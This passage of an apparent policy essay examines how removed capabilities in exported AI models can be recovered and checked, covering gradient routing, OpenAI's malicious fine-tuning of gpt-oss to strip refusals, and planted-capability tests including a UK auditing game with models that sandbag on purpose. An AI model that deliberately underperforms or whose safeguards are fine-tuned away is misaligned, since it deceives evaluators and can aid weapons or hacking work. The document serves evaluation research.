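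The second experiment used 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The model had 800 million parameters, and each module added 49 million. Deleting modules reduced performance on their subjects about as much as filtering did, and performance on general text stayed close to the ordinary model's.

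LoRA did about as well, and it has a clear advantage for an export because the developer can finish and save the export version before training on any of the sensitive text. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, which would help the full version. Virology performance held steady with all four GRAM modules running, while running all four LoRA add-ons made every subject worse.

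The researchers then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of data filtering at every size, and the compute ratios for removed subjects fell as the models grew. But Roland and colleagues caution in a blog post that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects. The ratio falls because the ordinary model improves faster with size. A regulator worried about what a buyer can do would also need to know the absolute level of capability.

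The largest model took roughly $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train, about one thirty-thousandth of the $10^{26}$ in the American and Chinese rules. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

GRAM's fivefold saving comes from producing five profiles in one training run, where filtering needs a separate run for each. With four modules, a developer can switch subjects on and off in 16 combinations, so the saving could be larger if more profiles are needed. A seller who needs only a full version and an export version would save at most one run out of two.

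### A recovery test with half a million tokens

To test whether the reduced models could relearn the removed subjects, the researchers fine-tuned each one on about half a million tokens per subject (512 passages of 1,024 tokens). They went through the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt's removal.

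Roland and colleagues describe this as a test against a limited adversary, and say that even filtered models should partly recover with much more data or computing. The adversary is severely limited, since the *Deep Ignorance* attack used about 290 times as much distinct text. All 200 passes would cost less than $2 for the 800-million-parameter model and around $10 for the largest one, by the same arithmetic used for the cost of attacking protein models.

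The fixed budget also makes the results look better for larger models. Half a million tokens was about 22 percent of the smallest model's original text on each subject, but only 0.2 percent of the largest model's. Anthropic reports in its summary that bypassing the protection became relatively harder as models grew. This may be true, but an attacker restoring a larger model could collect more text.

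The LoRA comparison shows roughly what a larger budget could do. The researchers trained an add-on for a model that had seen only general text, using about 40 million tokens of virology, roughly 76 times as much as in the recovery test. Its compute ratio on virology reached about 0.95. They did this to build a full version, but a buyer with the export version could do the same. At this size, the computing would cost a dollar or two. The text would amount to about 6,400 papers, and the researchers got theirs from Europe PMC, a public repository.

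A frontier model has learned from far more virology text, so matching it would take more work. The attacks also measured only how well the models predicted text, and the medical experiments with DETER showed that this ability can return before factual knowledge. A more useful recovery test would increase the budget until the reduced GRAM model caught up with the full one, then do the same for a filtered model. If the GRAM model caught up on a much smaller budget than the filtered model, its core had probably kept some knowledge of the subject.

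### SGTM and mislabelled text

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), a forerunner of GRAM. SGTM reserves a small part of each layer for the subject the developer wants to remove. Text labelled as about that subject can change only the reserved weights. SGTM switches those weights off while training on some of the text labelled harmless. All other text trains the whole model as usual.

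One test of SGTM used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring SGTM's model back to the ordinary model's level, compared with 13 million for RMU. When biology articles were instead filtered out of the training data, the attacker needed 85 million tokens. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science matched SGTM's 92 million.

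SGTM's main advantage is its robustness to labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it normally. With SGTM, absorption should direct most of what the model learns from that document into the reserved weights, because those weights already handle the subject.

Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the subject to remove. They left the labels off 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

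$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

By the same definition, leakage under data filtering is always 100 percent. SGTM's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these are tiny.

GRAM gave a similar result when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. They ran and trained the core and every module on unlabelled text. The compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. This is the best reason to prefer GRAM to filtering, since no developer can label trillions of words perfectly.

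In both tests, the researchers chose the unlabelled text at random. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of documents, perhaps laboratory notes or forum posts in another language. If the module had never trained on anything similar, it might not absorb them. The blog post on GRAM lists this as an open question.

Strict separation also has a cost for the full version. With SGTM's default settings, the model was poor at biology even before the researchers deleted anything, performing like an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less computing. Looser masking cut that penalty to 30 percent, but removal became somewhat weaker. The setting $p_{\text{as}}$ creates the same conflict in GRAM, as these compute ratios from the children's stories show:

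| How often sensitive text updates the core | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

A developer who wants the best domestic product has a reason to choose a high value. The export version would then lack the module but keep most of the capability. A regulator should ask for this setting and for the training records that confirm it.

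### Checking a file with a part missing

A checker can easily tell whether a module is missing by looking at the dimensions of the export file, because each module in the 800-million-parameter model adds 640 units to the MLP in each of 24 layers. A checker who has the full version can also confirm that all the remaining weights are identical. None of the other methods gives an outsider such a simple way to establish how two versions are related.

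But this shows only that the seller deleted a module, and the core could still have the skill. The core learned from general web text as well as from the updates allowed by $p_{\text{as}}$. Roland and colleagues assigned labels by data source, so an educational web page about influenza counted as general. A dishonest seller could train the core on all the data, then delete a module that had learned very little.

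Hacking ability is especially hard to isolate in a module. The cybersecurity module learned from academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while nearly all the code went to the core. Deleting that module would remove knowledge that defenders use, and might leave much of the ability to write an exploit. The experiments don't settle this, because they measured how well models predicted papers, not whether the models could carry out an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that some sensitive capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

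Training after pretraining could also put the skill back into the core. Roland and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and don't know whether doing so would strengthen or weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) used gradient routing at this stage on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove a habit of cheating on tasks rather than a body of knowledge. If a developer trains the two versions separately at this stage, their cores will no longer match, and the checker can no longer use the simple comparison.

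A buyer can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Roland and colleagues' post suggested that the developer could monitor prompts, but this works only on a hosted model.

The export version therefore needs the same hostile testing as any other reduced model. Dario Amodei takes a similar position in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. He mentions modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release.

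### If the module leaks

A leaked module would give every holder of the export version the missing capability without any training, much as Fortify did for users of Netscape's export browser. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a deleted module's contribution back up from zero, the compute ratio on virology rose to about 0.98, and performance on general text didn't change.

The module is also much easier to copy than a whole model. At two bytes per weight, a module for the 800-million-parameter model takes up about 100 megabytes. LoRA add-ons have the same weakness. With data filtering, a thief would need to take all of the full version, because the two versions come from separate training runs and parts of one don't work in the other.

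A developer might reduce the risk by training the export core further until the module no longer works with it. Nobody appears to have tested how much training that would take, and the extra training would again break the exact match between the two files. Otherwise, the seller's claim has to include the assumption that the buyer doesn't have the module. That assumption is reasonable if the full version stays on the developer's own machines, but much weaker if domestic customers receive its weights, because each of them then has a copy of the module.

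## gpt-oss: testing a model by fine-tuning it for harm before release

A developer can test what a buyer could do with a model's weights by trying it before handing them over. The best-documented case is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download. In the summer of 2025, before the models were released, OpenAI's staff fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as good as they could at hacking and at the biology behind weapons. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

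gpt-oss wasn't an export version. OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and had cut some biology from its training data, but never claimed to have removed a capability. Still, the company had to answer the question a regulator would ask about an export version, which is how dangerous the model could become once somebody else can retrain it.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the ability to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That is a sensible upper limit, because a team that could train such a model wouldn't need OpenAI's. The budget is at least 20,000 times the cost of an attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, which was about $50. OpenAI didn't publish the cost of its own attack, and left cost estimates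 for later work.

The attack had two stages, both using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The testers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science test. The testers then trained it on biology or hacking tasks with the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few attackers have tools that good, so in this respect the test was probably harsher than a real attack.

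OpenAI chose this kind of training because it adds skills while leaving the model's reasoning mostly intact. It published only an outline of the procedure, to avoid instructing attackers, and kept the fine-tuned models private. It did not fine-tune the model to get better at speeding up AI research, the third danger the company tracks, because it thought gpt-oss was too far from a worrying level.

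### Biology scores

For biology, the testers trained the model to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and private biology questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

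OpenAI then ran four tests. One has long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and another has multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn only by working in the field. The third, ProtocolQA, has questions about what went wrong in 108 published laboratory procedures. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, has the same kind of questions about 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that aren't online.

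| Test (percent correct) | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Full attack | Best other open model | o3 | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | 0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

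The testers had removed o3's refusals too and given it a browser. The other open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused every one. Removing the refusals raised its score to 62.5 percent, three times the expert level, without any biology training. Many developers of open models report only how often the released model refuses, and gpt-oss would have looked harmless by that measure.

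The specialised biology training, by contrast, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points to the scores of the model with a browser and no refusals. gpt-oss may have had little left to gain, or the training may have been too weak. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, so they may not have reached the model's maximum performance. They would have needed to try the same attack on a model with a biology skill known to be recoverable to tell these explanations apart.

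### Hacking scores

The testers trained a second copy of gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. The model could browse the web, so they had o3 list every site with solutions to the puzzles and blocked them all. This was sensible because looking up an answer doesn't show that a model can hack.

Training raised the score on professional puzzles slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical summary published with the release, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3. On five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

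gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so the testers had no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help either. The model ignored it in 74 percent of attempts, and found something useful in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily on general tasks of this kind, and Wallace and colleagues think that is why more hacking practice added little.

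Every one of these models scored zero on the simulated networks. That is good evidence that they were all poor at long attacks in 2025, but the scores can't be used to compare them.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of puzzles the model would solve within $k$ tries as

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one try and $\alpha$ allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. At $\alpha = 1$ the tries are independent. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a hundred tries are worth only ten independent ones. After fitting this curve to their results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75 percent of the professional puzzles.

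They thought that needing 367 tries would deter someone attacking a live system, where failures attract attention, but not a well-resourced group looking for flaws in open-source code on its own machines. Anyone with the weights can search privately like this, so 367 tries does not count as much of a barrier in an export check.

### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's internal rules rate a model's biological capability as "High" if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below High. Fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, so OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss was below High too.

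That conclusion looks right for ProtocolQA, where the model would need to nearly double its score to reach the expert level. It is less certain for TroubleshootingBench, where the gap is five or six questions out of 52. o3 was also not far below the High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study, notes that o3 had beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests used earlier, all except ProtocolQA. In July 2025, OpenAI had also begun to treat another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

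OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. It considered this more important than in earlier releases because it could do almost nothing to limit harm once the weights were public. On most of the biology tests, it found another open model that scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

The evidence that gpt-oss added little is mixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the fine-tuned model and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI's own tests showed them to be competitive. The claim therefore depended partly on two new models that SecureBio didn't test.

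The comparison was biased against OpenAI, whose testers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, and ran the three rivals in the table without a browser. With equal treatment, the other models would probably have scored higher and gpt-oss would have stood out less. Even so, gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals on TroubleshootingBench, both before and after the attack. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a small amount of new biological capability.

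They also warn against relying on this comparison alone. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, a series of releases that each seem acceptable can end in a model with dangerous capabilities.

### Why the data filter made little difference

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. To measure the effect, the testers removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model whose training data hadn't been cut in the same way, and compared the two. They were about equally good at general science and mathematics, and they also scored about the same in biology, where gpt-oss should have trailed if the cuts had worked.

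Wallace and colleagues conclude that halving the data had no substantial effect, but don't establish why. The most likely reason is that the remaining half was enough. Important facts appear in many documents, so training on half of the documents will still cover most of those facts. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* was much more severe, removing every document that contained a listed term. Casper and colleagues suspect that whether a filter works depends on its details, and complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed.

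OpenAI's researchers found the result somewhat reassuring. They reasoned that if training on less biology did not hurt the model, an attacker might not gain much by training it on more. But they never tested this, and they list further training on the filtered-out documents as something that could have raised the scores. Anyone testing an export version made by filtering would have to try that attack first.

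### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with the researchers.

METR describes its task as intentionally narrow. OpenAI would consider advice about drawing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests if the advice concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could act on it within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

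The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Some of the changes were substantial:

- METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again.
- OpenAI added the training data with deliberate errors because METR wanted practice closer to what ProtocolQA measures.
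- It separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of skill.

OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to give the models several attempts on every test and keep the best result. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected it to add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information. The third was to compare refusals in closed and open models, which OpenAI thought would be uninformative because its closed models rarely refused these tests.

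METR and OpenAI disagreed most about the threshold for rating a model High. METR asked what scores would meet it, and OpenAI replied that it decides by weighing test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It didn't reveal what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

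METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR kept its conclusions but made one material cut at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison of the draft and published papers that concerned OpenAI's response to the advice about thresholds. Outsiders therefore couldn't see what had changed on the point where they most needed to.

### Could a regulator use the same test?

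OpenAI stated four of the five parts of a bounded claim, namely the attacker, the access, the task and, roughly, the budget, but did not disclose the score. A company can reasonably weigh many kinds of evidence before it releases its own product, but a regulator who has to approve a sale can't check that kind of judgment or tell whether the company changed its threshold after seeing the results. METR suggests a workable compromise in which the developer may update its thresholds but must show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

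The developer also chose the attacks, which is harder to fix. OpenAI had a reason not to test the model too thoroughly, because it wanted to release it, but it also had better training tools than any reviewer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that secrecy about tests may keep dangerous information from spreading, but also makes the tests hard to verify or compare. OpenAI's testers relied on fine-tuning, prompting and tools. Casper and colleagues list several other ways to alter a model, including merging it with another model and deleting some of its weights.

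A regulator should base the budget on the most capable person who might publish the result, since everyone else can then download it. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the research group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warn that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered copy to people who couldn't have done it themselves. Hundreds of such copies of gpt-oss have appeared since its release, according to *Can open weight models ever be safe*, an essay from the European think tank CFG. OpenAI's threat model left out one version of this problem, which METR illustrates with a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the weights.

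The tests used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI considered close enough to the final model. For an export licence, the checker should attack the exact file the customer will receive.

The attack's modest gains are also weak evidence of how much fine-tuning could restore in an export version. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at general tasks and had removed little from it, so fine-tuning had little to restore. The developer of an export version has deliberately removed a capability, and very small attacks have restored much of what unlearned models had lost. The same attack budget could therefore raise an export version's scores far more.

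### Later releases and government tests

In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release, and no other developer appears to have reported one since. Z.AI may be moving toward such testing. Its framework, written with Concordia AI, calls these tests "a necessary step for open-weight release", and the company let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights. But the framework mentions only "safety evaluations" for that release and does not specify whether anyone fine-tuned the model to cause harm.

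Governments have tested several open models. In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the previous model in Z.AI's line, and found its hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop exploits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a similar gap on narrow hacking tasks in its first public analysis of how far open models trail closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused to take programs apart but complied when asked again.

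The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 together and published a preliminary assessment on July 23, 2026, days before its developer released the weights. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*, reports that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive hacking. CAISI later scored it at 32 percent on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2.

Neither institute appears to have published a test of a frontier open model that it had deliberately fine-tuned for harm, so their results are lower bounds on what the models can do. Hacking ability may not be much higher than measured, since these models seldom refuse and gpt-oss gained little from extra training. In biology, a test of the released model could badly understate its ability, since gpt-oss went from 0 to 62.5 percent on one test once it stopped refusing.

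The British institute has people who can do this work, since its researchers helped attack the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* and the protein models. Academic and non-profit groups have also tested altered models after release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and found that the amount of dangerous capability this unlocked grew with model size. That study, like the one by Hossain and colleagues, used models that anyone could already download, whereas a regulator deciding on an export licence would need the results before the weights leave the country.

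## Planted capabilities: how often do checkers find what is there?

When a search for a capability finds little, as OpenAI's biology training of gpt-oss did, the model may have little of that capability, or the search may have been too weak to find it. A regulator can't judge which is more likely without knowing how often such searches succeed when the capability is present.

Researchers can measure this by planting capabilities. They give checkers models that have a capability ordinary testing doesn't show, and count how many the checkers find. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a chance $h$ that an export version still has the capability, and the checkers find a fraction $d$ of planted ones. If they never raise false alarms, the chance that the capability is still there after a failed search is

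$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d) + (1-h)}$$

If $h$ is 50 percent and checkers find nine in ten planted capabilities, a failed search lowers the chance to 9 percent. If they find only half, it lowers the chance to 33 percent.

### Unlocking a skill with a few examples

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a secret password. They could use the password to confirm that the skill was there. They then tried to recover the skill without the password, mostly from models with about 7 billion parameters.

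Fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on the others too, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the example answers came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed far below its full skill, however many examples it saw. This could be a problem for a checker testing for hacking skills beyond those of the available experts.

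They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers. It recovered most of the coding skill but did badly on mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

### Prompts against fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting, steering (changing a model's activations as it works) and fine-tuning on ordinary locked models and on a second kind that was harder to unlock. On code generation, fine-tuning unlocked the harder kind, but prompting did not.

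That result suggests checkers should rely on fine-tuning, but a later test of the same two kinds of model complicates this advice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to recover correct answers to multiple-choice questions. They used two versions of each kind of model, one built on a base model and one on a model trained to follow instructions.

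| Method (percent correct) | Ordinary, base | Ordinary, instruction-trained | Harder, base | Harder, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
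| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Prompts worked much better than fine-tuning on the ordinary locked models. This fits the earlier finding that unlocking multiple-choice skills takes hundreds of examples, since the fine-tuning here used only a small number. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. On the first model in the table, full fine-tuning averaged 28 percent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a checker who ran it once could easily have missed the skill.

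Niyigaba and colleagues did better with their own method. It looks for parts of the model that stop working together when the model underperforms, then retrains only those parts. The method scored about 52 percent on both ordinary models and had the best result of any method on the last model in the table.

In principle, fine-tuning should do at least as well as prompting because it can change anything in the model, but a short run on a few examples evidently may do worse. Fine-tuning still looks like the best single method for tasks with long answers, such as writing an exploit, but checkers need to try prompts too and report the highest score from any method.

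### The British exercise

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models had a hidden skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test at the UK AI Security Institute, where the checkers didn't know. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two.

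The checkers received the weights, the models' scores on up to five sets of tasks, transcripts of the tests, and a small model they knew to be honest, for comparison. They didn't have the passwords, the training data or the original models. Some of the honest models had odd but harmless habits, such as switching between languages.

The checkers first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes meant to detect deception from a model's activations. They then had another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune the models. The table shows their estimates, after each phase, of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

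| Model | Sandbagging? | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the checkers had judged only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. The probes had suggested that Cedar was sandbagging, but the checkers didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

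Fine-tuning on a single correct answer exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had held back. But the checkers no longer caught Oak. They ran out of time to train it on hacking puzzles, so they trained it on other tasks and saw no improvement on the puzzles. They took this as evidence that Oak was not holding back. When the researchers later trained Oak on one solved puzzle, its score on the puzzles rose by 35 percentage points.

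Training on a neighbouring subject sometimes works, as it did when Cedar improved on hacking puzzles after training on science questions, but Oak shows that a checker can't depend on it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests revealed nothing in either, so a check that only removes refusals could miss a hidden skill completely.

The checkers found one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. They had found one of two in an easier practice game, where they raised no false alarms. Their stated confidence was probably exaggerated, because the rules counted a hit only if they stated at least 90 percent confidence. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a detection rate. Even if the checkers had found both models, their true rate could have been as low as 22 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show at that level that they find at least 90 percent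 of planted capabilities, checkers would have to find 29 out of 29.

The exercise was also stricter than an export check in one respect, because the checkers had to say whether a model was underperforming on purpose. A regulator mainly needs to know how well the model can perform. Fine-tuning worked much better for raising the sandbagging models' scores than for distinguishing them from models that weren't sandbagging.

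### Revealed or taught?

Training on one correct answer also improved honest models, such as Baobab, which gained 10 points on hard science questions. Fine-tuning taught most of the models to play tic-tac-toe nearly perfectly, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the example. Oak's gain from fine-tuning is also suspiciously large, since its password raised its score by only 13 points.

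Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. If a model translates French like a professional when asked to, it already had the skill, but if the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, the prompt may have supplied it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about fine-tuning, where good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour that it wouldn't have produced by itself.

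A bounded claim fails if the score passes the limit within the budget, whether the training taught the skill or revealed one already in the weights. A buyer has little reason to care which happened, but a regulator does. If the training taught the skill, the buyer could probably have taught it to another model, so the sale may have added little. If the training revealed the skill, the seller's removal failed.

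The two cases can look identical before training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training had to put into the model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{final}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th answer just before it trains on that answer, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is its average loss on new questions after training. Both are in bits. A model that guesses among four options has a loss of 2 bits.

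In an invented example, two models each train on 1,000 questions and reach a final loss of 0.5 bits. The first guesses on the first ten questions and then performs at its final level, so its total loss above that level is $10 \times 1.5 = 15$ bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions, which gives a total of about 750 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, and the second probably had to learn it.

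The measure can mislead when a skill is easy to learn. A model that has never played tic-tac-toe might need very few bits to copy one winning sequence. The number of bits also depends on the training method. Donoway and colleagues illustrate the idea with simple mathematical examples, not tests on large models.

A more direct approach is to give the same training to a model that never had the skill. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, did this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the test material existed. They trained it on up to 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors, and its accuracy rose significantly on others it hadn't seen. It couldn't have been remembering the answers, so it must have learned patterns in the questions that helped it guess. A checker who saw the same rise in an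 unlearned model might have concluded that the unlearning had failed.

A prompt can also raise a model's score without recovering a removed capability. Feng and colleagues found a string of text that raised a small Llama model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 39.9 to 53.8 percent, although the model had not undergone unlearning. They found the string using a copy of the model trained on the answers, so the result shows that a prompt could add information, but not that ordinary prompt attacks do.

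With a suitable comparison model, a checker can estimate how much of a rise comes from what the export version had kept:

$$\text{retained} \approx (E_1 - E_0) - (N_1 - N_0)$$

$E_0$ and $E_1$ are the export version's scores before and after the training, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the scores of the model that never had the skill. If the export version goes from 10 to 60 percent and the other model goes from 10 to 25, the training accounts for about 15 points of the export version's 50-point gain and retained knowledge for about 35.

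Roland and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested GRAM. The reduced model relearned the removed topics about as well as models trained on filtered data, which suggests that it had kept almost no extra knowledge of them.

The two models must differ only in the skill, or the estimate will include other differences. For example, a model that knows more general biology will learn virology faster, even if it has never read any virology. Roland and colleagues could train matching models because theirs were small. At frontier scale, a matching model would require another full training run, so a checker would probably have to use a rival model of similar general ability and accept a rougher estimate.

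### Planted models and real sellers

An honest seller may believe that unlearning has worked when it hasn't. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow unlearning as one way a developer could create hidden underperformance by mistake, so planted models are relevant here. But a locked model still has the complete skill, and Greenblatt and colleagues usually gave their models extra training in the task before locking them. After unlearning, the remaining skill may be partial or damaged, and checkers may need many more examples to bring it out.

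A high detection rate on locked models could therefore overstate how well checkers would do on an honest seller's model. In a test with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock a skill when the lock had been there from the start of training. Unlearned models with known leftovers, such as those in Deeb and Roger's experiments, would be better practice for checking an honest seller's model.

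Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to imitate a developer who deliberately hides a skill, though they mention Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions from inspectors. The British exercise did imitate such a developer, but its rules barred the first team from training models against tools that examine activations, a restriction that a dishonest seller wouldn't face.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the choice of planted model can greatly affect whether a checker finds the capability. The models had to find flaws in code, and the researchers briefly fine-tuned each one on a weaker model's answers. This raised the share of harder flaws reported from 1 to 61 percent for an ordinary locked model, but only from 0 to 8 percent for a model built to resist such training. A little more training overcame that resistance,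 but a checker who had stopped after the brief fine-tuning would probably have concluded that the model lacked the capability.

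## How an outside laboratory could check an export version

Nobody appears to have published a full check of an export version, but researchers have already tried most of the steps separately. An outside laboratory could combine them in this order:

1. Agree on the exact claim and the attacker's budget.
2. Obtain the export version, the full version and a comparison model that never learned the capability.
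3. Attack the export version in several ways, starting with almost no budget and rising to the agreed limit.
4. Report the cheapest attack that brought the capability back.
5. Repeat the check after each update.

### Fixing the claim

The seller, the laboratory and the regulator need to agree on all five parts of the bounded claim (attacker, access, budget, task and score) before testing starts. If they choose the passing score afterwards, the seller can argue that the result was close enough.

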